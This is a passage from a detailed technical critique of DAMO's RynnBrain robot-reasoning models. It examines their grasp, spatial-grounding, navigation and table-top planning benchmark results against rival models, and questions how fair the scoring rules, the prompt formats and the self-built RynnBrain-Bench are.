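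The wording of DAMO's question may have lowered the VMRD scores further. DAMO used the same instruction for both tests, asking how the robot should grasp "the object" without naming it. That works for a photograph of one object, but in a pile it doesn't identify which object is meant. This wouldn't affect the scores if DAMO cropped the images or accepted a grasp on any object, but the technical report mentions neither.

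### What a grasp score of 14 or 27 means for a robot

If DAMO used the usual test, RynnBrain-8B placed the gripper acceptably about one time in four on Cornell-Grasp and one in seven on VMRD-Grasp. A robot that relied on these rectangles alone would need a lot of retries. But the scores don't measure whether a robot picks the object up, and they can overstate or understate how often it would.

Some grasps that fail the test would work. For example, a marked grasp might be a rectangle 60 pixels long and 20 wide, placed across a pen. If the model places the same rectangle 13 pixels further along the pen, the IoU drops to 21% and the answer fails, although the gripper would hold the pen just as well. Accepting a match with any of several marked grasps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

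Some grasps pass the test but would fail on a robot. The rectangle is flat, so it leaves out how far down the gripper should go and which direction it should approach from. It also doesn't show whether the arm can reach the position or would hit something on the way.

DAMO's own robot trials show that Cornell-Grasp scores are only loosely connected to real grasping. RynnBrain-VLA, the variant that outputs robot actions, was trained further from RynnBrain-2B, which scores 20.9 on Cornell-Grasp. RynnBrain-VLA picked up an object in 24 of 30 trials on a real arm. Its instructions contained a point to act on and a box around the object, but no grasp rectangle, and it had learned the grasping movement from demonstrations with the same arm.

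In RynnBrain 1.1, DAMO replaced the rectangle with a single contact point and an angle, and left the remaining decisions to the system that moves the arm. Li and colleagues show example images of the new ability but give no score, because they know of no standard measure that reliably reflects whether a contact point would work. They also report no results for Cornell-Grasp, VMRD-Grasp or the two ShareRobot tests.

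### Larger models

No model leads on all five tests in the larger group. An asterisk again marks DAMO's own runs of rival models.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | RoboBrain 2.0 32B | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 54.0 | 65.5 | 26.4* | 15.1 | 53.1 |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | 43.2 | 35.3 | 26.9* | 17.5* | 13.9 | 47.2* |
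| ShareRobot-Trajectory (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29* | 0.35* | 0.57 | 0.36* |
| Cornell-Grasp | 33.6 | 0.3* | 33.2* | 14.5* | 0.0* | 29.9* |
| VMRD-Grasp | 14.5 | 0.7* | 10.9* | 6.2* | 4.8* | 8.0* |

RoboBrain 2.0 32B has the lowest trajectory error by a clear margin. Its team includes some of the researchers who created ShareRobot, which gave the model an advantage on this test. Size or training must also have made a large difference, because the 7B version has an error of 0.55, the worst in its group. DAMO took both figures from elsewhere, so they aren't strictly comparable with RynnBrain's if the original testers handled the number of points in a path differently.

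Gemini 3 Pro's 6-point lead on RefSpatial-Bench amounts to about 13 images, which is within the margin of error. DAMO also took that score from elsewhere. In DAMO's own tests for the July report, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 27.0 on RoboSpatial's pointing questions. The two benchmarks differ, but both include questions that require finding a free spot in a photograph, so a model that is among the best at one should not be so weak at the other. DAMO's settings or the way it read the model's coordinates may have lowered the score. Any such problem didn't affect every test, since DAMO's run on Cornell-Grasp put Gemini 3 Pro within half a point of RynnBrain.

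Li and colleagues argue that for tasks of this kind, training on coordinates helps more than making the model bigger. Their average over several location tests supports this, but the RefSpatial-Bench results look different. Qwen3.5, the base model for RynnBrain 1.1, scored 30.0 on that test at 2B, 37.3 at 9B and 69.3 at 122B. Without any of DAMO's training, the 122B version beat both the 8B RynnBrain from February and its 9B successor, which scored 67.2. DAMO's training raised the 122B score to 79.1.

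## RynnBrain-Bench, the test DAMO built itself

A robot fetching something it saw earlier must find the moment in its video that shows the object, then mark where the object is. None of the 14 embodied benchmarks from other groups requires both steps. Dang and colleagues say they built RynnBrain-Bench to fill this gap. They argue that existing tests mostly cover either questions about scenes, with the objects named in words, or pointing in a single image. That is a fair reason, but DAMO made both the test and one of the models tested, and it ran the competing models itself.

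RynnBrain-Bench has 12,000 questions on 3,616 clips of first-person household video. The questions cover 21 abilities, which DAMO reports as six scores. For Object and Spatial, the model answers in words or numbers. For Grounding, Area, Affordance and Trajectory, it chooses a key frame and marks a box, a region, a point to act on or a path.

### How DAMO made the questions

The clips come from DAMO's own recordings inside homes. *RynnEC* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an earlier DAMO model, describes one such collection of 20,832 videos from more than 200 homes. The people filming used a stabiliser, took different routes through the rooms, and varied the lighting and camera height. Each video had to include turns in both directions and at least two close-ups, to imitate a robot looking around.

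AI models found the objects in the clips and drafted questions about them, and human annotators checked the results over several rounds. DAMO also adjusted the mix of objects to resemble that of real homes. While building RynnEC's benchmark, it had found that the mix varied a lot between homes, so a model's score depended on which homes were in the test. To estimate a typical mix for that benchmark, it used GPT-4o to go through 500,000 pictures from 39,000 homes.

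Many of the Object and Spatial questions identify things by position instead of by name. In one of DAMO's examples, the model gets a bounding box for one object in frame 0 and for another in frame 2, and must work out how far apart the objects are (1.02 metres). Object questions cover counting and nine properties, such as an object's material, state or function. Spatial questions cover sizes, distances and positions, as well as how the camera has turned or would need to turn.

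### Scoring one answer

One of DAMO's examples is the request "Lift the patterned pillow on the far left of the sofa." The model receives a clip's frames in order, with an instruction to choose a key frame and then give one point in it. RynnBrain-CoP, the variant that marks places as it reasons, returned frame 7 and the point (347, 369).

Under the benchmark's rules, a program first checks whether frame 7 contains a correct answer. If the pillow is out of view there, the score is zero, however good the point would have been in frame 8. If the frame is valid, the program measures the distance d from the model's point to the nearest correct one. The score is

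$$s = e^{-d}$$

The image's width and height again seem to count as 1 each. If the nearest correct point is (427, 429), the model's point is 0.08 away horizontally and 0.06 vertically, so d is 0.10 and the answer scores 0.905.

This rule is lenient. A predicted point in the opposite corner of the image from the correct one is 1.41 away and still scores 24%. A model that always pointed at the centre of a valid frame would score at least 49%, and about 69% if the correct points were spread evenly over the image.

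The rule for Grounding is much stricter. A box counts only if its IoU with the correct box exceeds 0.5, and there is no partial credit. A box with the right size and vertical position can be off sideways by just under a third of its width and still count.

For Area, the score is the share of the model's points that fall inside the correct region. A model that places three points inside and one outside scores 75%, while a model that places only one point, inside the region, scores 100%, so the rule doesn't reward covering more of the region.

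For Trajectory, the score falls exponentially as the discrete Fréchet distance between the model's path and the correct one grows. Dang and colleagues don't publish the constant that sets the rate, so readers can't convert a Trajectory score back into an error in the image. An answer in the wrong frame scores zero on all of these location tests.

GPT-4o grades the written answers to Object and Spatial questions. It marks some simply right or wrong and gives others between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. Numerical answers get partial credit under VSI-Bench's rule, mean relative accuracy, except for angles, which have a rule of their own:

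$$\mathrm{RoA} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\delta}{90}\right)$$

RoA stands for rotational accuracy, and δ is the difference in degrees between the model's output and the correct angle, measured the shorter way around the circle. If the robot needs to turn 10 degrees and the model outputs 350, the error is 20 degrees and the score is 0.78. VSI-Bench's rule would score the same output 0, because 350 is 35 times as large as 10.

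### RynnBrain-8B against Cosmos-Reason2-8B

RynnBrain-8B leads on all six scores, by anything from half a point to 34 points.

| Test | RynnBrain-2B | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 70.7 | 71.2 | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| Spatial | 57.2 | 59.9 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| Grounding | 79.1 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| Area | 54.6 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Affordance | 89.4 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
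| Trajectory | 66.6 | 64.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 |

Dang and colleagues don't give the number of questions used for each score. If DAMO divided the 12,000 questions evenly, each score would have a margin of error of about 2 points. The leads on Object, Spatial, Grounding and Area are far too large to be luck. The half-point lead on Trajectory is too small to be meaningful, and RynnBrain-2B scored higher there than the 8B version. DAMO's training included more than half a million trajectories, yet it raised the 8B model's Trajectory score by only 1 point over Qwen3-VL-8B.

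RynnBrain's 6.5-point lead on Affordance understates the difference between the models, because the scoring rule compresses differences near the top of the scale. If both models always chose a valid frame, their scores would correspond to typical errors of about 0.10 of the image for RynnBrain and 0.18 for Cosmos-Reason2.

Cosmos-Reason2's Affordance score implies that it chose a valid frame on at least 84% of the questions, because an answer with a wrong frame scores zero and any other answer scores at most 100%. Either it was already good at choosing frames, or so many frames are valid that choosing one is easy.

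DAMO didn't publish how often each model chose a valid frame. This is a weakness in a test meant to combine finding the right moment with marking the right place, because without that number readers can't tell how much each skill contributes to RynnBrain's lead.

### Training on the same kind of material

RynnBrain's leads on Object and Spatial, 34 and 28.5 points, are larger than its lead over Cosmos-Reason2 on any benchmark from another group. The most likely reason is that DAMO trained RynnBrain on very similar questions.

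DAMO's training data includes sets with the same names as the six tests: RynnBrain-Object, RynnBrain-Spatial, RynnBrain-Grounding, RynnBrain-Area, RynnBrain-Affordance and RynnBrain-Trajectory. The training questions are presumably different from the test questions, but they come from the same kind of home recordings and the same process. The training sets include 712,000 questions about objects in home video and 300,000 examples of finding an object in the video. DAMO also had people annotate 6,000 video segments for each of areas, affordances and trajectories.

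For RynnEC's benchmark, DAMO used ten homes that it kept out of the training data. Dang and colleagues don't say whether they did the same for RynnBrain. If the training data included other clips from the test homes, RynnBrain could have learned the layout of those rooms.

Keeping the homes separate would fix only part of the problem. RynnBrain would still have been trained extensively on DAMO's style of filming and phrasing questions, while Cosmos-Reason2, as far as we know, was not. RynnBrain-8B leads Cosmos-Reason2 by 17 points on VSI-Bench, which also tests sizes, distances and directions in indoor video. That gap is probably a better measure of the difference in spatial ability than the 28.5-point gap on DAMO's own test, though DAMO also trained on material close to VSI-Bench.

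The 2B model's scores support the same conclusion. It is within 3 points of RynnBrain-8B on every test, and on Object, Spatial, Grounding and Affordance it beats every rival in both of DAMO's tables, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. A model that small is unlikely to understand household scenes better than all of them in general, but it has learned this set of tasks very well, which is useful for a robot that needs those tasks.

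### How the required format affects the scores

The benchmark also requires a particular notation. To mark an object, the model must write an opening tag, a frame number, two corners of a box and a closing tag. RynnBrain was trained on this notation, with instructions worded almost the same as the test's. The other models had only a single line of instructions explaining it.

Some of them evidently didn't manage it, as the results for larger models show.

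| Test | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | RoboBrain 2.0 32B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 73.3 | 44.6 | 53.1 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 42.6 |
| Spatial | 59.3 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 11.6 | 30.7 |
| Grounding | 83.9 | 59.2 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| Area | 59.4 | 61.5 | 35.8 | 10.1 | 45.3 | 30.9 |
| Affordance | 90.5 | 86.0 | 83.3 | 48.7 | 76.1 | 86.2 |
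| Trajectory | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 61.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and RoboBrain 2.0 32B both score 0.0 on Grounding. An inability to find objects probably doesn't explain RoboBrain's zero, because the same model scores 76.1 on Affordance and its smaller 7B version scores 18.6 on Grounding. GPT-5.2 has a similar gap, with 83.3 on Affordance and 11.2 on Grounding. The strict IoU rule would lower scores, but it is unlikely to produce zeros over hundreds of questions.

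A more likely cause seems to be a gap in the instructions. DAMO told the models to give coordinates between 0 and 1000 for Area, Affordance and Trajectory, but the published instruction for Grounding omits this range. Suppose a cup fills the box from (500, 500) to (600, 600) on RynnBrain's scale. A model that answered in pixels would give (960, 540) and (1152, 648) for a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The scoring program would read this as a box near the right edge of the picture, so a perfect answer would score zero.

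RynnBrain had learned the scale in training. Cosmos-Reason2-8B, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro all score about 59 or more on Grounding, so they must have used it too, at least most of the time. The scale's absence from the instruction would therefore explain the very low scores but not RynnBrain's lead over Cosmos-Reason2. But DAMO's question text may have stated the scale, or its program may have rejected the answers for some other reason. Rerunning the test with the scale in the instruction would be an easy way to find out.

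The Object and Spatial questions contain notation that DAMO's instructions don't explain. A model has to infer that the numbers describe a box, which frame they belong to and which coordinate comes first. Google's robot model puts the vertical coordinate first. If Gemini 3 Pro interpreted the boxes that way, it would often have answered about the wrong object.

In DAMO's 2025 tests, Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing coloured boxes on the video for models that couldn't take a marked region as input. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.0 on object properties, ahead of DAMO's own RynnEC-7B at 61.4. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored only 44.6 on RynnBrain-Object. The two Gemini scores come from different sets of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but such a drop is easier to explain by the notation than by Google's models getting worse at recognising household objects.

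DAMO's own figures for Gemini 3 Pro changed too. In July, Li and colleagues listed higher scores without explaining the change: 58.4 on Object (up from 44.6), 38.5 on Spatial (up from 29.0), and 62.1 on Grounding (up from 59.2). With the July figures, RynnBrain-30B-A3B's lead on Object falls from 29 points to 15. The July table also gives Cosmos-Reason2-32B the same four location scores as the 8B version, which looks like a copying mistake.

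NVIDIA's next model, the 8B Cosmos 3-Nano, narrowed the gap with RynnBrain in marking locations but not on Object or Spatial. In the July results, it scores 72.9 on Grounding and 52.0 on Area, up 13 and 14 points from Cosmos-Reason2-8B, and its 67.9 on Trajectory is higher than RynnBrain-8B's score. It gained less than 3 points on Object and lost 5 on Spatial. One would expect this pattern if unexplained notation were lowering rivals' scores on Object and Spatial, though NVIDIA may also have put more effort into pointing.

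Despite DAMO's advantages, Gemini 3 Pro beats RynnBrain-30B-A3B on two of the six tests. Its lead on Area (61.5 to 59.4) could be chance, but the larger one on Trajectory (72.0 to 66.8) probably isn't, and GPT-5.2 also beats RynnBrain on Trajectory. These two tests may be the fairest comparisons in the benchmark, because their instructions give the scale and their questions don't depend on reading boxes.

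### RynnBrain-CoP: reasoning with marked points

RynnBrain-CoP (short for "chain of point") writes out its reasoning before it answers, adding a frame number and coordinates whenever it mentions an important object or area. DAMO argues that reasoning in words alone can drift away from what is in the picture, and that marking locations ties each step to something visible.

DAMO built it from the ordinary RynnBrain in two stages. In the first, a much larger Qwen model wrote step-by-step reasoning for location questions and bracketed the things it mentioned. Human annotators checked the text and marked each thing in the frame that showed it most clearly. DAMO then trained RynnBrain on the finished examples.

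The second stage was reinforcement learning on 30,000 examples. For each question, the model wrote five answers and a program gave each a reward r. Training made an answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the other four:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the five rewards, which measures how widely they vary. Training makes an answer with a positive A more likely. DAMO mostly kept questions on which the first-stage model scored between 40 and 80, because the model learns little from questions that are too easy or too unclear. DAMO also added some questions on which the model had chosen the wrong frame.

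RynnBrain-CoP's training rewards closely follow the benchmark's scoring rules. The formula for Area is the same, and for Trajectory both use the discrete Fréchet distance with the same kind of exponential. DAMO therefore trained the model to raise almost exactly the scores it then used to compare it with other models.

DAMO compared the models on Affordance, Area and Trajectory, with every rival in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons before answering. The table shows those results beside the same models' scores from the main comparison. The main comparison's averages are simple means of the three scores.

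| Model | Comparison | Affordance | Area | Trajectory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | Thinking | 90.3 | 59.6 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| RynnBrain-8B | Main | 90.4 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Thinking | 83.9 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Main | 86.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| MiMo-Embodied 7B | Thinking | 85.3 | 47.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| MiMo-Embodied 7B | Main | 84.4 | 49.4 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
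| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking | 56.7 | 20.4 | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Main | 82.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 | 58.8 |

In the thinking comparison, RynnBrain-CoP leads Gemini 3 Pro by almost 9 points on average and the runner-up, MiMo-Embodied, by 8. But Gemini 3 Pro's scores there are about 11 points lower on both Area and Trajectory than in the main comparison. Against Gemini's better results, RynnBrain-CoP leads by only 0.6 points on average and is slightly behind on both Area and Trajectory.

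Dang and colleagues don't explain why the same model has two sets of scores. Thinking may have made it worse at these tasks, or longer answers may have caused more formatting errors. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B similarly averages 17 points less than the ordinary one, but GPT-5.2 has identical scores in both comparisons. In July, Li and colleagues again listed the higher scores for Gemini 3 Pro on all three tests, so those are the better ones to use.

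Comparing RynnBrain-CoP with the ordinary RynnBrain-8B is more informative. RynnBrain-CoP gained almost 7 points on Trajectory and 3 on Area, and stayed level on Affordance. Dang and colleagues credit the mix of reasoning and marked points. They may be right, but RynnBrain-CoP was also trained on extra human-made examples and with reinforcement learning on the test's own measures. DAMO reports no results for a version with the same extra training that reasoned only in words, which would be needed to separate these effects.

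One of DAMO's own examples also shows that the marked points don't fully determine the answer. When asked to move black chopsticks from a container to a rack, RynnBrain-CoP marked the chopsticks in frame 2 with a box whose right edge is at 206. It then wrote that the path starts at the chopsticks, but the path it gave in the same frame starts at 258. That is outside the box by about 5% of the image's width, which is enough for a gripper to miss the chopsticks.

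## Navigation and multi-step planning tests

DAMO's navigation and planning results don't include Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 or Cosmos-Reason2, so these tests can't support the claim that RynnBrain surpassed either model. The results come from two post-trained variants, RynnBrain-Nav and RynnBrain-Plan, not the general RynnBrain model. DAMO could have given the same extra training to Cosmos-Reason2, but not to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is closed.

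Both tests require many decisions in a row, so one mistake can affect the decisions that follow. On a question-and-answer benchmark, a wrong answer affects only that question. A robot that takes a wrong turn has to continue from the wrong corridor, where the directions no longer match what it sees.

### Following directions through a scanned building

R2R-CE and RxR-CE put a simulated robot inside 3D scans of real buildings and give it written directions. One R2R-CE instruction is to go through a door and over a walkway, then wait on a white circular rug. After each camera image, RynnBrain-Nav chooses to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop, which ends the attempt. All scores below are for buildings that weren't in the models' training data.

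RxR-CE is harder than R2R-CE. Its routes average 15 metres instead of 10 (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *StreamVLN*), and some instructions run to more than 200 words. According to *SC²-WM* (2026), the RxR-CE robot is also wider, with a radius of 18 centimetres instead of 10, and it can't slide along an obstacle it bumps into, so it gets stuck more easily. RxR-CE routes may take a detour, while R2R-CE routes are always the shortest way to the goal.

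Dang and colleagues give RynnBrain-Nav's forward step as 30 centimetres and its turn as 15 degrees. The usual step is 25 centimetres, as in Hong, Cai and colleagues' *SimpleVLN* (2026). *MATCH* (2026) gives the RxR-CE turn as 30 degrees. The 30-centimetre step may be an error. If it isn't, RynnBrain-Nav moved slightly differently from the models it was compared with.

### Five ways to score a route

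*Robostral Navigate* (2026), which describes a navigation model from the French company Mistral, defines four of the measures:

- Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal.
- Oracle success is the share in which it comes within 3 metres at any point, even if it then walks away.
- Navigation error is the distance from the final position to the goal. It follows a walkable route, so a goal just behind a wall can still be far away.
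- Success weighted by path length (SPL) gives less credit for a success that involved a detour.

For N attempts, SPL is

$$\mathrm{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the distance the robot covered. Suppose a robot makes three attempts, and the shortest route is 10 metres each time.

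| Attempt | Distance covered | Final distance from goal | Success | Oracle success | Credit in SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there | 10 m | 1 m | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| Takes a detour | 12.5 m | 2 m | yes | yes | 0.8 |
| Passes the goal and keeps going | 16 m | 6 m | no | yes | 0 |

The success rate is 67%, oracle success is 100%, the navigation error is 3 metres and SPL is 60%.

None of these measures checks whether the robot went the way it was told. Normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW) does, by comparing its whole path with the correct one:

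$$\mathrm{nDTW}=\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}}{3\,|R|}\right)$$

DTW matches the points of the two paths in order and adds up the distances between matched points in metres. |R| is the number of points on the correct path, and the 3 is the success distance. nDTW depends on the total distance, unlike the discrete Fréchet distance used for hand and object paths, which depends on the largest gap. If the two paths are 1.5 metres apart at every point, nDTW is about 61%.

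SPL and nDTW can conflict on RxR-CE because SPL rewards taking the shortest path, while nDTW rewards following the described route. When that route is roundabout, a shortcut to the goal raises SPL but lowers nDTW.

### RynnBrain-Nav against StreamVLN

StreamVLN, a 7B model by Wei and colleagues, is the strongest rival in DAMO's table that also uses a single ordinary camera. Wei and colleagues' paper contains two slightly different sets of scores for it, one in the text and one in the main table. DAMO used the set in the text.

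| Measure | RynnBrain-Nav-8B | StreamVLN, as DAMO lists it | StreamVLN, its own main table |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE success | 58.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 |
| R2R-CE oracle success | 71.6 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| R2R-CE SPL | 49.6 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| R2R-CE navigation error (lower is better) | 4.92 m | 4.98 m | 4.90 m |
| RxR-CE success | 56.1 | 52.9 | 54.4 |
| RxR-CE SPL | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 |
| RxR-CE nDTW | 59.6 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
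| RxR-CE navigation error (lower is better) | 6.20 m | 6.22 m | 5.65 m |

RynnBrain-Nav has a slightly higher success rate on both tests. *GlanceNav* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,839 attempts in this part of R2R-CE, which gives each score a margin of error of about 2 points, so the 1.7-point lead there could easily be luck. The 3.2-point lead on RxR-CE is more convincing because the English part of that test has 3,669 attempts, but it shrinks to 1.7 points with the score from StreamVLN's own table.

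On R2R-CE, StreamVLN takes more direct routes than RynnBrain-Nav. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful attempts, which is 91% for StreamVLN and 85% for RynnBrain-Nav. On RxR-CE the two are about equally efficient, but RynnBrain-Nav follows the described route less closely. That matters if, for example, someone tells a robot to take the hallway because the living room floor is wet.

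The navigation results in the text of DAMO's report don't match its table. Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain-Nav has the lowest navigation error on both tests, 4.92 metres each time. The table lists its RxR-CE error as 6.20 metres, so they probably copied the R2R-CE figure by mistake. Neither error is the lowest, since ETPNav, an older system that uses panoramic views and depth sensors, has errors of 4.71 metres on R2R-CE and 5.64 on RxR-CE. Dang and colleagues also describe RynnBrain-Nav's R2R-CE SPL as second best, which is true only among single-camera models.

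### Reaching the goal and failing to stop

In about 240 attempts on R2R-CE, RynnBrain-Nav came close enough to the goal to succeed but ended too far away, which accounts for the 13-point gap between its oracle success and success rates. It failed 18% of the attempts in which it got that close, compared with 11% for StreamVLN.

Dang and colleagues conclude that their model is good at finding the general area but imprecise about where to stop. The results fit that conclusion, but some of the oracle successes may be accidental. A robot that wanders more is more likely to pass near the goal without recognising it, and RynnBrain-Nav's successful routes on R2R-CE were less direct than StreamVLN's.

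The way DAMO collected extra training data could also be part of the problem. Ordinary demonstrations show a robot making no mistakes, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn how to recover from one. A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this. The partly trained model steers, a shortest-route program supplies the correct action at each place the model reaches, and the developers add those examples to the training data.

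Dao and colleagues found that the details of this method strongly affect stopping. Their expert program overrode the model's attempts to stop until the robot was very close to the goal. When they trained their model to copy the actions the robot had carried out, oracle success rose from 58.0% to 70.3%, but the success rate didn't improve. The model had learned some of its own earlier mistakes, along with the expert program's tendency to keep going.

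They then replaced those actions with the correct ones, let the model stop once it was near the goal, and added ordinary demonstrations. The resulting model had an oracle success rate of 70.6% and a success rate of 63.7%. It got near the goal about as often as RynnBrain-Nav does, but its success rate was 5 percentage points higher. Dang and colleagues don't describe how they labelled their own DAgger data, so this is only a possible explanation.

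### What RynnBrain's general training added

The best evidence for RynnBrain in this area is a comparison with its base model, Qwen3-VL. DAMO trained navigation models from both on the same data, without repeated rounds of DAgger, and tested them on R2R-CE. The RynnBrain version led by 7.2 points in success rate and 7.6 in SPL at 2B, and it also led at the other sizes. RynnBrain's general training data has no category for navigation, so training on other tasks seems to have helped, perhaps by giving it a better ability to locate objects in a room.

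Both model families improved from 2B to 8B parameters, but the 30B mixture-of-experts models did no better than the 8B ones.

Repeated data collection with DAgger raised RynnBrain-Nav's success rate about as much as the general training did. The rate rose from 50.6% to 56.4% after one round and to 58.5% after a second. A third round made little difference.

RynnBrain-Nav's final lead over StreamVLN on R2R-CE may come from additional rounds of DAgger and not from a better starting model. StreamVLN was trained with one round, and RynnBrain-Nav was level with it after the same number. Both teams used 450,000 clips from the same three navigation datasets and another 300,000 from a fourth, and DAMO copied StreamVLN's way of arranging the data as a conversation. The match isn't exact, because StreamVLN also trained on general video questions and started from a different vision-language model.

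### Newer and missing navigation models

Dang and colleagues call RynnBrain-Nav's results state of the art, but better single-camera models already existed. CorrectNav, a 7B model released in August 2025, scored 65.1% on R2R-CE and 69.3% on RxR-CE, but DAMO omitted it from its table. If two of the 16 records in the announcement were for navigation, they were records only among the models DAMO listed.

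Scores have risen a lot since then. The table shows success rates for some models released later in 2026. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes one of them, from another Alibaba team.

| Model | Released | Size | Cameras | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | August 2025 | 7B | one | 65.1 | 69.3 |
| RynnBrain-Nav | February 2026 | 8B | one | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav | June 2026 | 8B | one | 65.7 | 73.4 |
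| Qwen-RobotNav | June 2026 | 8B | several | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Robostral Navigate | July 2026 | 8B | one | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| SimpleVLN | October 2026 | 9B | one | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| GlanceNav | November 2026 | 4B | one | 71.9 | 73.6 |

In these tests, Robostral Navigate picked points to walk to, and the simulator's route-finder helped by taking the robot from one point to the next. The other models in the table don't all control the robot in the same way either, so small differences between their scores mean little, but the gap between RynnBrain-Nav and the top score is not small.

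Hong and colleagues' results are the most awkward for DAMO because one of their models starts from the same Qwen3-VL-8B as RynnBrain-8B but has none of DAMO's embodied training. After training with demonstrations and DAgger, it reached 64.2% on both R2R-CE and RxR-CE. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for completing the route then raised its scores to 74.4% and 76.4%, respectively. DAMO doesn't report a reinforcement learning stage for RynnBrain-Nav.

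The input format may also have lowered RynnBrain-Nav's scores. The model receives the whole route so far as one long conversation of images and actions. When Hong and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B on R2R-CE, it scored 35.7% with a conversation format and 53.6% with a fresh prompt at each decision that included a few selected earlier images. A running history doesn't always hurt performance, since GlanceNav keeps one too, but it stores only a limited set of images and a compressed summary of the rest.

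RynnBrain's general training probably helps with navigation, as DAMO's comparison with Qwen3-VL indicates, but the choice of navigation training seems to matter more. It would be interesting to apply Hong and colleagues' method to RynnBrain-8B, which anyone with enough computing power could do.

### Planning on a table top, with a person as the hands

DAMO tested RynnBrain-Plan on four household tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The model receives an image of the table, writes the next step with coordinates for the object or place involved, and gets a new image once the step is done. A person carries out the steps with a hand-held gripper, so failures should come from the model's planning rather than a robot arm's execution.

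| Task | Easy | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | Put each type in a row | Rows must go on either side of a mug, and fruit in a bowl must stay there |
| Tidying a desk | Put thin pens in a holder, line up thick pens by colour, remove rubbish | More pens to line up, and used paper cups to remove |
| Laying out tableware | Share it among three people | Cups must be on each person's right, and there is a fourth person |
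| Clearing a table | Two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder | More plates, then cups, rubbish and a bin |

The score is task progress, the percentage of subtasks completed by the end. Trained annotators judged the attempts. DAMO ran each task five times per model and averaged the results. The comparison models were Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B.

DAMO trained RynnBrain-Plan on 100 expert demonstrations for each of the first three tasks, but none for clearing a table. The scores below are for easy, medium and hard, in that order. The last column is for a version that DAMO trained on separate steps instead of whole conversations.

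| Task | RynnBrain-Plan-8B | RynnBrain-Plan-30B | 30B without dialogue history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | 100 / 100 / 75 | 85 / 91 / 62 | 75 / 30 / 0 |
| Tidying a desk | 100 / 41 / 55 | 84 / 92 / 75 | 58 / 10 / 0 |
| Laying out tableware | 92 / 61 / 78 | 95 / 62 / 75 | 28 / 0 / 0 |
| Clearing a table (no demonstrations) | 100 / 71 / 30 | 100 / 90 / 100 | 95 / 0 / 0 |

Dang and colleagues show the rivals' scores only in a chart and give a few approximate values in the text. On the hard desk task, both Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL made almost no progress. On the hard version of clearing a table, Gemini 3 Pro reached about 60% and Qwen3-VL less than 10%. RynnBrain-Plan-30B led in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the medium tableware task.

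With only five attempts per setting, one complete failure lowers an average by as much as 20 points, so the difference between 85 and 100 on the easy fruit task could come from a single bad run. The largest gaps, such as 75% against almost nothing, are much harder to explain by luck. The results also don't follow the difficulty labels very well, since both models did better on the hard tableware task than on the medium one. The published instructions for the medium and hard desk tasks are identical, so either the objects on the desk made the difference or DAMO printed the wrong text.

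### The value of dialogue history

When the models aren't trained on whole conversations, the 30B model's average over the 12 settings falls from 84% to 25%, and the 8B model's from 75% to 23%. Neither makes any progress on a hard task. In a conversation, the model can use the steps it has already planned. With only the current step, it has to infer from the image what remains to be done, and it may repeat a step or mix up which cup was meant for whom.

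Dang and colleagues don't say whether Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL received the earlier steps and images. If they didn't, the missing history could explain their near-zero scores on the hard desk task, since it also reduced RynnBrain-Plan to zero. It probably isn't the full explanation, though, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on the hard clearing task, which suggests that it had some history or could manage without it.

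### The 300 demonstrations

RynnBrain-Plan was trained on demonstrations of three of the four tasks and, as far as DAMO's description shows, its rivals were not. The demonstrations would have taught it how to plan, but they also showed what DAMO counted as one step, how to word it and what a finished table should look like. A rival could produce a sensible plan and still lose points for arranging the fruit differently.

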